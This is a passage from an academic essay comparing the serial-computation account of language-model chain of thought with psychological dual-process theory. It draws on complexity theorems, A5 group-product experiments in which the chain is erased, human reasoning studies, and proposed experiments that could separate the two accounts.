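| Proportional to $\log n$ | About 10 | At most those solvable with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | About 1,000 | Everything an automaton can do, and at most what memory proportional to $n$ allows |
| Any power of $n$ | 1,000,000 for $n^2$ | Exactly P, the problems solvable in a number of steps bounded by a power of $n$ |

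Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic chain helps, and Li and colleagues show that in their setting it adds nothing beyond AC⁰. The reason is that there are few short chains. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^{\log_2 n} = n^{\log_2 V}$ chains of length $\log_2 n$. This is a power of $n$, so a wide circuit can examine all the chains at once, discard those the model would not have written, and read the answer from the one that remains.

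By the same reasoning, a chain of $(\log n)^2$ tokens fits in a circuit whose depth is only of order $\log n$, as *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* points out. These compressions place no practical limit on the circuit's width. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and $n = 1{,}024$, the circuit would have to examine about $10^{47}$ ten-token chains, so writing ten tokens may help a great deal in practice.

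Li and colleagues also prove that a transformer with a chain of $T$ tokens can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can. They number the gates so that each one comes after the gates that feed it. To write token $i$, attention fetches the earlier tokens that hold the inputs of gate $i$, the small network computes the gate, and the model writes the result. If each gate is a multiplication, the chain for the eight rotations has seven tokens, whether it follows the running product or the tree.

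The number of tokens needed therefore grows with the size of the computation, not its depth. *A Formal Comparison* contrasts this with looped transformers, which can process a whole level of the tree in one repetition and so need repetitions in proportion to depth.

To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on four tasks. For addition on a clock face, which is easy to do in parallel, a single layer could be enough. The other three probably need long sequences of steps:

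- composing permutations, which resembles combining rotations;
- repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder;
- working out the value of a given circuit.

Without a chain, the models needed very many layers for these three or failed altogether, but with one they succeeded once the number of layers passed a small threshold.

These results bear on the third premise of the critics' argument, that a difference in amount cannot make a second system. More passes of the same network take a transformer from TC⁰ to P, so a difference in amount can decide whether a problem is solvable. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, essentially all known results for transformers without a chain fall inside TC⁰. A defender of the dual-process reading might welcome this, but the classes group problems, not the mechanisms that solve them.

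### What a trained model can do without its chain

The theorems so far concern expressivity, showing that some setting of the weights could solve a problem. He and colleagues instead study a particular model that has already been trained, by whatever method. They start from the observation that a fixed number of forward passes is still a shallow circuit. Five passes, for example, have five times the depth of one, which is still constant. The depth grows with the length of the question only if the chain does too.

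They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy of any shallow circuit on it:

$$\text{ceiling}_n(d, s) = \max_{C}\; \Pr_x\big[\,C(x) = y(x)\,\big],$$

where $y(x)$ is the correct answer to question $x$, and $C$ ranges over circuits with depth at most $d$ and at most $n^s$ gates. (Strictly, the circuits may also use random bits.) The two limits must be fixed in advance, or the maximum would always be 1, since a circuit could store all the answers for any single $n$. A task is serial if its ceiling stays below 1 by some fixed margin as $n$ grows, and maximally serial if the ceiling sinks to the rate of pure guessing.

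Whether a task is serial depends on which questions are likely to come up. If almost every list of rotations contains at most three that move the object, a shallow circuit can pick them out and multiply them, so the ceiling on its accuracy is close to 1 even though other lists remain hard.

He and colleagues prove three inequalities.

**Necessity** concerns what happens when an experimenter replaces the chain with filler or a copy of the question and then forces an answer. The answer then depends only on the question and the replacement text, not on the thousands of passes the model may have run to write the original chain. The remaining computation is a shallow procedure that produces the replacement, followed by one pass, so the model's accuracy is at most the ceiling.

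**Depth** concerns attempts to produce the chain cheaply. Let a shallow circuit write imitation chains, and let $\eta$ be their average distance from the model's own, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap. Then

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \eta.$$

The proof erases the chain by replacing it with the imitation. This changes the accuracy by at most $\eta$, and by Necessity the resulting accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. If a model always multiplies rotations correctly and the ceiling is 1/60, then $\eta$ is at least 0.983. The theorem matters because it rules out a small distance, whereas a large distance can arise because two chains express the same reasoning in different words. Therefore, no training method can compress the reasoning for a serial task into a fixed number of tokens.

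**Locality** concerns the final token. The model produces its answer in one pass over the question and the finished chain, so a shallow circuit must be able to read the answer from those two texts. All the serial work happens earlier, while the model is writing the chain. Cached keys and values from earlier passes do not change this, since one pass over the finished text would reproduce them all. Any serial work carried from one pass to the next must therefore be carried in the tokens.

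Locality also clarifies the earlier dispute over whether a chain adds computing steps or memory. Passes add depth only because each leaves a result that the next one uses. Without that memory, a thousand passes in this setting would be a thousand shallow computations run in parallel, not serial computation.

A chain can also be much easier to check than to write. Each running product follows from the previous one and the next rotation, so a single pass can test every step at once and combine the results with an AND gate.

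Li and colleagues support their account with the observation that examples with incorrect reasoning steps in the prompt can still improve a model's answers. They infer that the form of a chain matters at least as much as its content. The observation does not conflict with necessity, which concerns the chain that the model itself writes after reading those examples.

None of the three theorems requires the chain to be readable or to describe accurately how the model reached its answer. The proofs use only the flow of information from question to chain to answer, so they would hold whether the model had one mode of processing or two.

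### Products in the group A₅

To test the theorems, He and colleagues chose a task with a known ceiling, multiplication in the group A₅. A group is a set of moves that one can combine and undo, and A₅ consists of the 60 ways to rearrange five objects using an even number of swaps. The input is a random list of $n$ elements and the answer is their product, so a random guess is right 1 time in 60.

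A₅ is suitable because, as far as anyone knows, a shallow circuit cannot extract any partial information about the answer. In S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, a circuit can count the odd permutations in the list to tell whether the product is odd or even. That leaves 60 candidates and an accuracy ceiling of 1/60, twice the guessing rate. Parity doesn't help in A₅ because all its permutations are even.

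The argument that A₅ is hard on average uses a scrambling trick. Draw random elements $r_0, \dots, r_n$ and replace each $g_i$ with $r_{i-1}^{-1} g_i r_i$. In the product of the new elements, each $r_i$ in the middle meets its own inverse and cancels. For a list of three,

$$(r_0^{-1} g_1 r_1)(r_1^{-1} g_2 r_2)(r_2^{-1} g_3 r_3) = r_0^{-1}\,(g_1 g_2 g_3)\, r_3.$$

The scrambled list is completely random, but anyone who knows the first and last of the random elements used to scramble it can recover the original product from the scrambled one. If a shallow circuit did noticeably better than 1/60 on random lists, one could scramble any list many times, run the circuit on all the copies in parallel, and recover the right answer from the pattern of results. A shallow circuit could then solve every list, including the hardest.

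No such solution exists if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which is unproved, because multiplication in A₅ is among the hardest problems in NC¹. The three inequalities hold without this assumption, but the ceiling's value of 1/60 depends on it, and He and colleagues assume a slightly stronger form in which every shallow family fails at all sufficiently large lengths. The result that linear chains add power also depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The claim that logarithmic chains cannot decide whether a path leads from one point of a directed network to another requires a different unproved assumption, L ≠ NL. L and NL are the classes of problems that ordinary and nondeterministic machines, respectively, can solve with logarithmic memory.

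If numbers have a fixed number of bits, no conjecture is needed. Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, then replaces A₅, and mathematicians have proved that the best accuracy AC⁰ circuits can reach on it tends to one half as the string gets longer.

He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to write the running products and then the answer. Four-layer models reached an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128. When they replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.015 and 0.019, about the 0.0167 expected from guessing.

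They also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, on lists of 32 elements. Models trained with three different algorithms scored between 0.71 and 0.80 with a chain, and erasing the chain left them at chance, as before. They had to start from partly trained models, because when a model already got every answer right, all its responses earned the same reward and training had no signal to learn from.

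Other models had to answer without a chain. To give them the best chance, the researchers trained them to predict the correct running product at every position of the input, then measured how far into a list each model could go with at least 90% accuracy at every position. Models with two layers managed about 8 elements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. The lists had at most 128 elements, so the eight-layer figure may not be a firm limit. For two and four layers, the number stayed the same however long the list was. The theorem's limit on fixed-depth models therefore appears at lengths that an experiment can reach. Because the theorem is asymptotic, it sets no limit on short problems, and a four-layer network does not need a chain for 20 rotations.

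One further experiment supports the theory less well than He and colleagues suggest. They trained four-layer models to write only every second running product, or every fourth, and so on. These models all performed at chance and only the full chain worked, so the researchers concluded that a chain must grow with the input. But a chain that lists every second product also grows with the input, and each of its steps multiplies just two new elements into the total. A four-layer model that can track 30 elements in one pass has enough depth for that, so the failure must come from training.

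### When failure without a chain proves little

These experiments repeatedly show a gap between what a network could compute and what it learns to compute. A proof that a single pass cannot do something applies to every model, trained or not, but a proof that a chain makes something possible does not guarantee that a trained model will do it. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their theorems do not show that a transformer can learn to use its steps effectively.

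He and colleagues included two comparison groups that also have 60 elements but a ceiling of 1. One is $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$, which describes the moves of a clock hand. The other, $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, is not commutative, but a shallow circuit can still compute its products. With feedback at every position, the models without a chain solved $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ at 128 elements. They reached only 25% on $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, because they learned the part of the product that depends on counts and guessed among the four remaining candidates. With feedback on the final answer alone, the models learned nothing on either group, even for products of eight elements in $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$.

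The difference is even larger in full-sized language models. The researchers described the A₅ task in words to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They presented each element as a named orientation, such as "Upright-North", and stated in the prompt how every rotation changes every orientation. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens before naming the final orientation. The table gives the largest model's accuracy with its full chain and, after the slash, with filler in place of the chain.

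| Length of list | A₅ | $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ | $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 elements | 0.62 / 0.01 | 0.60 / 0.01 | 0.65 / 0.03 |
| 6 elements | 0.37 / 0.02 | 0.32 / 0.01 | 0.45 / 0.03 |
| 8 elements | 0.29 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.24 / 0.01 |
| 16 elements | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Ceiling of the task | about 1/60 | 1 | 1 |

The A₅ column fits the theory, but the columns for the other groups are nearly the same. He and colleagues had expected erasing the chain to barely hurt performance on the two comparison groups, and they report that this expectation was wrong. They conclude that the models compute all three kinds of product one element at a time instead of using the shortcuts.

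Limited depth cannot explain the result for four elements, because merging them in pairs takes only two levels, and a two-layer network trained for the purpose tracked eight. A likelier cause is that the shortcut was hard to see. The models were given the clock-hand problem as 60 arbitrary orientation names and a long table, with no indication that the moves were additions. By contrast, a circuit with a ceiling of 1 has the meaning of the names built in.

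Counting marked items in a text, another task that a shallow circuit can do, gave a similar result. Erasing the chain lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 2 points at problem size 4 and by 80 points at size 16.

The ceiling is only an upper bound on accuracy after the chain is erased, so a model may score well below it. If a model keeps its accuracy without a chain, a shallow solution exists for problems of that length. If its accuracy collapses, the task may require serial computation, or a shallow solution may exist that the model didn't learn in training. The same caution applies to the mathematics benchmarks on which He and colleagues erase chains, where the ceilings are unknown.

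The effect of shuffling the chain is even harder to interpret. He and colleagues built two transformers that write identical chains for A₅ and always answer correctly. When they shuffled the tokens, the model that answers with the most frequent token kept an accuracy of 1.000. The other model, which first checks that the chain is in its usual order, fell to an accuracy of about 1/60.

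## What would count as a second system

The theorems about depth count steps, and they leave open whether the steps of a chain of thought amount to a second system. That depends on what a second system is, and psychologists have used the phrase for at least four things:

- a separate mechanism, with parts that the other kind of thinking does not use;
- a separate type of processing, which theorists identify by what it requires, such as working memory;
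- a cluster of features that go together, such as being slow, conscious and rule-based;
- a second way of using one mechanism.

A model that writes a chain can meet one of these descriptions and fail another.

### From two systems to two types

The psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 as neutral labels for about a dozen theories that had developed separately, with different names for the two kinds of thinking. He listed the theories alongside the properties proposed in each. Evans (2008) compiled a fuller list and found the descriptions remarkably consistent across theories. Some theorists also proposed two brain systems, an evolutionarily old one that people share with other animals and a recent one that is distinctively human.

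Evans and Stanovich both later gave up the labels "System 1" and "System 2". In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), they explain that "System 1" sounds like one thing, whereas automatic thinking includes emotional regulation, specialised modules, implicit learning and skills that have become automatic through practice. The labels also suggest exactly two locations in the brain, which most theorists don't want to claim. Sotala (2019), in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, quotes a 2012 chapter in which Evans compares Type 2 systems to "ad hoc committees" that form for one problem and then disband.

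Evans and Stanovich define two types of processing instead of two systems. Type 1 processing does not require working memory and is autonomous, meaning it runs whenever its trigger appears. Type 2 processing requires working memory and involves cognitive decoupling, the ability to reason about a supposition while keeping it separate from belief. In Sotala's example, someone who wants an apple from a tree imagines knocking it down with a stone. She doesn't come to believe that the real apple is on the ground, because she is reasoning about a mental copy. Speed, seriality, consciousness and the use of rules are typical correlates on this definition, but any of them may be absent.

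Evans and Stanovich hold that a real difference in type implies distinct cognitive and neural systems, and they reject only the idea that there are just two such systems. Evans treats working memory as a single central resource that Type 2 thinking uses, so it is the obvious candidate for a component that Type 1 thinking can do without.

### Do the features go together, and does one set of principles suffice?

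Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul, in the 2009 critique mentioned earlier, doubted that the features of the two systems reliably occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer expressed the same doubt numerically in 2011. Six two-way distinctions allow $2^6 = 64$ combinations, but a strict two-system theory permits only the two in which all six features belong to the same system.

David Melnikoff and John Bargh added counterexamples in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), which Sotala summarises. A skilled typist does not consciously monitor her fingers, which sounds like Type 1, but she starts typing only when she intends to, which sounds like Type 2. In the bat-and-ball problem, the answer "10 cents" comes to mind whether people want it to or not, but only if they are trying to answer the question. Melnikoff and Bargh also pointed out that nobody had measured whether the features correlate.

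Evans and Stanovich had already called the 64-cell argument a straw man. They knew of no theorist who claimed that the features align perfectly, and they argued that no field of psychology could meet such a standard. In their view, distinguishing two types of processing requires only one feature that is both necessary and sufficient.

That is logically fair, but anyone who accepts it can no longer infer Type 2 processing from slowness or explicit rules. The reply also makes the distinction depend entirely on the remaining feature, the need for working memory. Evans and Stanovich list Type 1 processing as not requiring working memory, but elsewhere in the article they write that it makes "minimal demands" on it, so the two types may differ only in how much working memory they use.

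Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also argued that a single set of principles explains both kinds of judgment, since both apply rules. Evans and Stanovich respond that any automatic process a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so the fact that both kinds follow rules doesn't show whether their mechanisms differ. The argument from the forward pass has the same weakness.

The experimental evidence is harder to dismiss. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people whether the conclusions of syllogisms followed from the premises. The table gives the share who accepted the argument as valid.

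| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Both logic and belief affect the answers. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see two rules in conflict here, and Evans and Stanovich concede that these figures alone show two influences, which a single process could weigh against each other. They base their case on the finding that belief influences answers more and logic less when people face a deadline, as in the studies mentioned earlier, or a second task that occupies working memory. If a deadline only made the task harder, people would guess more often, all four percentages would drift towards 50%, and both influences would shrink.

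A single-process theorist can still explain this by supposing that people use an easier rule when they lack the capacity for the more demanding one. Evans and Stanovich find this implausible. They cite brain imaging in which answers that follow logic even when it conflicts with belief are associated with activity in right prefrontal regions linked to executive control. They also cite the neuroscientist Matthew Lieberman, who argues that if deliberate thought were a more intense form of the same processing, the same regions should become more active. The studies he reviewed found activity in different regions instead, though there were still relatively few such studies in 2013.

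*Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their article, argues that the model they end up with closely resembles the single-process theory they oppose. In that model, Type 1 processing supplies a default answer and Type 2 processing may or may not intervene. But a low-effort process, followed by a more effortful one if the person is able and motivated, can also be described as one process that varies in effort.

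### De Neys's proposal

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) criticises what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that deliberation can produce some answers that intuition cannot. He considers this assumption independent of the dispute between single-process and dual-process theories.

One of his examples has two trays of marbles, and drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray holds 10 marbles, of which 1 is red, and the large tray holds 100, of which 9 are red. The chance of winning is 10% with the small tray and 9% with the large one, but many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. On the traditional account, intuition suggests the large tray, and only deliberation can take the ratio into account.

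This creates a puzzle about how anyone knows when to deliberate. Intuition can't detect a conflict with an answer that it cannot produce, and if deliberation has to do the detecting, the person must already be deliberating. De Neys concludes that intuition must often produce both answers, because people have practised ratios since school until some of that knowledge became automatic. He represents the strengths of the two intuitions as $I_1$ and $I_2$, each between 0 and 1, and defines the person's uncertainty as

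$$U = 1 - |I_1 - I_2|.$$

Deliberation starts when $U$ exceeds a threshold and ends when $U$ falls below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. Someone whose intuition for the large tray has strength 0.9 and whose intuition for the small one has strength 0.3 has $U = 0.4$ and picks the large tray immediately. If her intuition for the small tray has strength 0.7 instead, $U$ is 0.8 and she starts to think. She may find no good reason for the large tray, so the strength of that intuition drops to 0.2, $U$ falls to 0.5, and she stops and chooses the small one. De Neys admits that the formula is probably too simple, since two very weak intuitions give the same uncertainty as two very strong ones.

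His evidence includes experiments in which people answer quickly and then get time to reconsider. People who reach the correct answer frequently gave it the first time, but often struggled to justify it until they had thought about it. In studies of cooperation, limiting deliberation increased generous choices by an average of only 3.1%.

Commentaries published with the article raised several objections. Even if intuition produces both answers, selecting one might require deliberation. Practice shows that some fast process could reach any conclusion that people reach slowly, but it doesn't show which fast processes can. Things other than conflicting intuitions, such as a hard-to-read typeface, also seem to trigger deliberation.

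If exclusivity is false for people, both kinds of processing can reach the same answer, so a model's correct immediate answers, such as GPT-4's on the lure items, do not count against a dual-process reading. But the theorems of the previous section imply that a model without a growing chain cannot reliably compute long products of rotations, whatever its training. Exclusivity therefore holds for models on such serial tasks. It presumably holds for people too, since nobody can work out the product of forty rotations by intuition.

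### A serial process made from fast steps

Some philosophers hold that the second system is the first one running repeatedly on its own output. Daniel Dennett gave an early version of this view in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). The brain does most of its work in parallel, while conscious thought is serial. Dennett proposed that serial thought is a virtual machine (software that makes one kind of computer behave like another) running on the brain's parallel hardware.

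He imagined how the habit might have begun. An early speaker asks aloud for help when nobody else is there, hears his own question, and finds that he can answer it. The spoken question has carried information between two parts of his brain that had no good internal connection. Later speakers learn to do the same silently.

Peter Carruthers developed a similar idea in his chapter of *In Two Minds* (2009), a collection that Evans edited with the philosopher Keith Frankish. On his account, a person mentally rehearses an action, such as saying a sentence, and the brain broadcasts the resulting image to many Type 1 systems at once. They respond with inferences, feelings and new candidates for rehearsal, and the cycle repeats. Frankish, in the same volume, treats System 2 as a virtual system, something people do, instead of a separate part of the brain. In long division, for example, the written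 layout breaks a hard problem into easy ones, and the person solves each by intuition, writes down the result and looks for the next.

Sotala reaches this view from Evans and Stanovich's definition. To multiply 17 by 24 in one's head, one can calculate $10 \times 24 = 240$, then $7 \times 24 = 168$, and add them to get 408. The first product feels automatic to him, as $2 + 2$ does. He considers the whole calculation Type 2 because working memory holds 240 during the next step and keeps the original problem intact, so that one knows which step comes next.

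Sotala then goes through the first ten examples of System 2 activity in Kahneman's book and breaks each down in this way. For example, when someone counts the letter "a" on a page, a Type 1 process recognises the letter and working memory holds the count. Some components belong to Type 2 alone, such as the memory store and the rules for what to trigger next, but they can do nothing without Type 1 processes to supply and transform the contents. Evans and Stanovich do not draw this conclusion. Sotala also relies partly on introspection to judge what is automatic.

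The parallel with a chain of thought is close. A forward pass corresponds to a fast step, and the written token holds its result for the next one. The serial-computation account of language models is therefore roughly the same as Frankish's account of people, and he does not conclude that people lack a System 2. Someone who accepts his view can agree that a chain is only repeated passes of one network and regard those passes as the way Type 2 processing is implemented.

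However, repeated forward passes alone are not enough to count as a second system. A model writing a birthday greeting also runs repeated passes and reads its own words, and we wouldn't call that deliberation. The later passes must also use the earlier results to solve the problem.

If deliberation is a series of quick steps, people in a hurry might rush every step without skipping any. Prystawski and Goodman tested this with a row of five lights in which each neighbouring pair either always matched or always differed. Participants learned the neighbouring pairs, then had to predict any light from any other, and half of them had only five seconds per question. If the deadline had stopped people from reasoning, their accuracy would have barely changed on neighbouring pairs and dropped to chance on distant ones. But the 81 participants with the deadline did considerably worse even on neighbouring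 pairs, and their accuracy did not fall more steeply with distance than the other group's.

That fits a reasoner who takes every step but makes more mistakes at each. Because a light is either on or off, two mistakes cancel, so with an error rate of $p$ per step the chance of a correct answer after $n$ steps is

$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2p)^n}{2}.$$

For $p = 0.1$ this gives 90% after one step and about 70% after four. Prystawski and Goodman then modelled the effect with small transformers that worked through all the steps, and imitated having less time by reading each prediction from an earlier layer. A model can therefore save computation by taking fewer steps or by computing less at each one, and people may have both options too.

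The result doesn't refute Evans and Stanovich, who expect Type 2 thinking to range from careful to quick and casual. They call these variations modes and distinguish them from types. The experiment also doesn't show what people do when an intuition conflicts with the steps, because the task with the lights had no tempting wrong answer.

### Applying the four meanings to a model with a chain

A model with a chain of thought most clearly lacks a separate mechanism, because the same stack of layers produces every token. Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, reaches a similar conclusion from psychology. His version of dual-process theory separates implicit from explicit processes by how they represent things (in distributed patterns or in symbols) and how precisely they work, rather than by speed. He argues that language models match human intuition, and that explicit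 symbolic processes must be added to capture the whole mind.

Sun cites studies in which models share human tendencies, such as reasoning more accurately when the logically correct conclusion is also believable. These studies mostly date from 2022 and 2023, before reasoning models. They show only that models have something like intuition, and people have the same tendencies even though they also think explicitly. A model that writes a program for separate software to run comes closer to what Sun asks for than a model that writes a chain of thought.

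A chain of thought matches some features of the Type 2 cluster but not others. It is slow and serial, and it often states rules in words. Wei and colleagues found that it helped larger models but made smaller ones perform worse, which resembles the link between Type 2 processing and cognitive ability in people. But a chain is much less limited in capacity than human working memory, and there is no agreed way to test whether any of it is conscious. Since the features don't always occur together in people, a partial match is weak evidence for or against a second system.

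The definition by working memory gives a clearer answer if we count the text that a model writes and then uses as its working memory. The question is a poorer counterpart, even though the model reads it when answering immediately, because psychologists don't call a printed page the reader's working memory. By this standard, the A₅ experiments are the clearest case of a model using working memory. The models that solved the task fell to guessing once the researchers erased their running products.

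Put this way, the working-memory criterion and the serial-computation account are nearly equivalent. The Locality theorem implies that any serial work carried from one pass to the next must be in the tokens, so a model that gains serial steps from a chain is also using the chain as memory. A chain meets neither description if the model could have given the same answer without it. The test under this definition is therefore whether the model's answer depends on the chain, not just whether the model wrote one.

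Cognitive decoupling is harder to assess. A chain can contain "Suppose $n$ is even", derive a contradiction and drop the assumption, which looks like supposition. But nothing in a standard transformer marks a token as supposed rather than asserted. Later passes can attend to either kind, so the model has to learn to keep them apart. The markers around a reasoning model's chain roughly separate the working from the final answer, but they don't separate assumptions from beliefs within the working.

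The weights provide a different kind of protection, because nothing a model writes in a chain changes them. Supposing that Paris is in Italy cannot overwrite what the model learned in training, so confusion can arise only within the text. Beliefs do influence suppositions, as the believable conclusions in Sun's examples show, but this also happens in people, so it cannot by itself disqualify models.

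Decoupling may not need a chain of thought. Asked which currency Parisian shops would have taken in 1990 if Paris were in Italy, a large model could plausibly answer "lira" in its first few tokens. If so, the model handles a supposition in a single pass with no intermediate text, and one of the two marks that Evans and Stanovich expect to find together in people can appear in models without the other.

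Monitoring and override require a first answer, something that detects a problem with it, and something that replaces it. A chain does not always contain a first answer. A model that starts the bat-and-ball problem with $2x + 1.00 = 1.10$ may never have settled on 10 cents, and the fact that it would have given that answer if forced to respond immediately doesn't show that it overrode anything. A chain that reads "10 cents. Wait, that would make the total $1.20" has the right form, but experiments on the model's internal activity are needed to tell whether the words describe the process that produced the final answer.

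In De Neys's model, intuition does the monitoring, so the monitor need not be a separate part. A language model has what this requires. A pass that gives "10" a probability of 0.50 and "5" a probability of 0.45 contains two competing answers, and using those probabilities as the strengths gives $U = 0.95$. The end of the chain also fits De Neys's model, because an ordinary forward pass assigns a probability to the closing token at every step, so the fast process determines when the slow one stops. The start fits less well, because in many products the developer or user decides whether the language model writes a chain before any pass has compared two answers.

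The idea of a second system as a second way of using one mechanism suits a chain of thought best. On Frankish's version, it is enough that the passes solve subproblems and build on each other's results, which the chains for A₅ do. A stricter version would also require the network to work differently during a chain than when it answers immediately, and we cannot tell whether it does from the flow of tokens alone.

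### Where the analogy breaks

Human working memory holds a few items, loses them within seconds without rehearsal, and lets new items replace old ones. Someone who counts the letter "a" keeps one number and updates it, while a model that counts in a chain writes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and all the numbers stay. The model will not lose the 240 while it works out 168, but it also cannot delete a mistake. It can only write a correction further on, and later passes can still attend to the wrong line.

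The chain is also outside the network. For Evans and Stanovich, working memory is a resource of the mind, whose capacity differs between people and predicts their general intelligence. A text file is not such a resource, so a strict reader of their definition could reject the chain. Frankish's account avoids this problem because it allows written symbols to be part of System 2 thinking. An external memory is at least easier to study, because researchers can read a chain, alter a line of it or replace it altogether. With a person's working memory, they can only load it with a second task.

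Scarcity is another difference. Evans and Stanovich argue that working memory is so limited that most behaviour has to rely on defaults, with deliberation only when difficulty, novelty and motivation combine. This argument does not apply to a model, which can write a long chain about $2 + 3$ if its training or settings lead it to. Apart from the maximum length of text the model can handle, the main limit on its chains is the time and money someone is willing to spend running it.

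## Predictions that separate the two accounts

Whether a chain of thought counts as a "second system" depends partly on the definition, but a definition matters to an experimenter only if it changes the result she expects. Many of the best-known facts about chains of thought don't help decide between the two accounts, because supporters of either would have expected them.

### Observations that decide nothing

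Chains raise accuracy on hard problems, which a serial theorist attributes to the extra passes and a dual-process theorist to deliberation. Both accounts can also explain why harder problems get longer chains, either because those problems take more steps or because models, like people, think longer about difficult questions.

Chain of thought could improve answers to a lure item like the bat-and-ball problem under either account. If it adds Type 2 processing, that processing should override the lure, "10 cents". But the problem also takes two steps, subtracting the one-dollar difference from $1.10 and then halving the remaining 10 cents. A model that has to write down the first result before it can compute the second would gain from a chain even if it had no tendency to answer "10 cents".

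Both accounts can explain why longer chains sometimes lower accuracy. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) compares these cases to overthinking in people, which fits the second-system account. On the serial computation account, each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

Bayes' rule shows why such observations carry no weight. If $S$ is the serial-computation account, $D$ the dual-process reading and $E$ an observation, then

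$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid D)} \cdot \frac{P(S)}{P(D)}.$$

When both accounts give $E$ a probability of 0.9, the middle fraction is 1, so observing $E$ doesn't change the odds. Psychologists have faced the same difficulty in studying people. Evans and Stanovich begin their article by quoting criticisms of dual theories, including Magda Osman's from 2004 that the evidence for them "is consistent with single-system accounts".

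### Five predictions

The two accounts make different predictions only in their strict forms. Under the strict serial account, a chain helps only by letting the model carry out more dependent steps than fit in one pass. Under the strict dual-process account, a chain brings in a kind of processing that immediate answers lack, which can detect and override a tempting answer.

The two accounts differ first over which tasks should benefit from a chain of thought. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) derives the serial account's prediction from the limited depth of one pass: a chain should be necessary for tasks that benefit from a lot of serial computation. On this account, it doesn't matter whether a task has a tempting wrong answer. The dual-process account predicts gains wherever there is a tempting answer to override, even if the right answer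 is one step away. Few dual-process theorists would deny that long multiplication also needs Type 2 processing, so the accounts disagree about shallow tasks with a tempting wrong answer.

The accounts also differ over how the gain grows. Suppose a problem takes $k$ dependent steps in a row and one pass can manage $c$ of them. Once the chain has covered $m$ steps, the last pass can finish the problem if

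$$m \ge k - c.$$

With $c = 3$, a model must write out 2 steps of a 5-step problem and 8 steps of an 11-step problem. The gain on any single problem can therefore arrive suddenly even on the serial account, so a sudden jump is not evidence of a switch into deliberation. The serial account predicts that the jump comes later for longer problems. If the chain instead works by engaging a different kind of processing, the gain should arrive after about the same amount of text whether $k$ is 5 or 11.

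Testing this requires a way to count dependent steps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) represents a task as a graph in which each point is one use of a skill and arrows connect it to the results it needs. A written solution lists each point after the ones it depends on. For example, building a sorted tree by inserting 1, then 2, then 3 gives three points in a line, because each insertion needs the tree left by the previous one. $k$ is the length of the longest path through the graph.

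The two accounts also differ on whether the wording of the chain matters. The Locality theorem concerns the information the tokens carry, whether or not they form sentences. A serial theorist should therefore expect a list of running products, a private code or a vector fed back into the network to work as well as an explanation in English. Someone who identifies Type 2 processing with explicit, rule-based verbal thought should expect the explanation to do better than the list. Filler of the same length is a useful third condition because it carries no intermediate results. The model needs training on each format. Otherwise, the explanation could do better only because the model has had more training on sentences.

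If a chain of thought helps by adding depth, adding depth another way should replace it. A looped transformer that runs its layers $R$ times can do very roughly $Rc$ steps, where $c$ is the number it can do in one pass. With $c = 3$ and four loops, it should be able to solve an 11-step problem without a chain. A strict dual-process theorist thinks the deeper network has better intuitions but still lacks supposition and monitoring, and so expects a chain to keep most of its benefit. *SanSi* (2026), whose looped model solved longer problems with each added loop, describes the model's work as "System 1.5 thinking". A dual-process theorist who accepts an intermediate category like this can explain either result.

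Finally, the accounts differ about what happens inside the network. On the serial account, a chain adds passes but engages no distinct system, so working out 7 × 24 in the middle of a chain should use the same internal processes as answering "What is 7 × 24?" immediately. On the second-system account, there should be a distinct state that begins with deliberation, persists across subjects as different as algebra and law, and includes monitoring for errors. Blocking that state should remove the benefit of the chain and leave immediate answers intact.

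| | Serial-computation account | Dual-process reading | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tasks that gain | Those with more dependent steps than one pass can manage | Those with a tempting wrong answer, even if shallow | Shallow lure items |
| 2. Growth of the gain | Longer problems need more written steps | The gain arrives once deliberation starts | The chain length at which accuracy rises, for short and long problems |
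| 3. Medium | Anything that carries intermediate results | Reasoning in words has a benefit of its own | Sentences against bare results, after training on both |
| 4. Extra layers or loops | They replace the chain, up to the depth they add | They leave most of the gain in place | The chain's gain in a looped model |
| 5. Inside the network | The same processes throughout | A distinct mode with a switch and monitoring | A state shared by chains on unrelated subjects |

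### Versions that predict nothing distinct

Some versions of each account are consistent with every result in the table. On the serial side, one is the bare claim that every token comes from the same forward pass, which is true by design whatever the experiments find. Another is the claim that a chain helps on deep tasks and not on shallow ones, when a task's depth is inferred from whether the chain helped.

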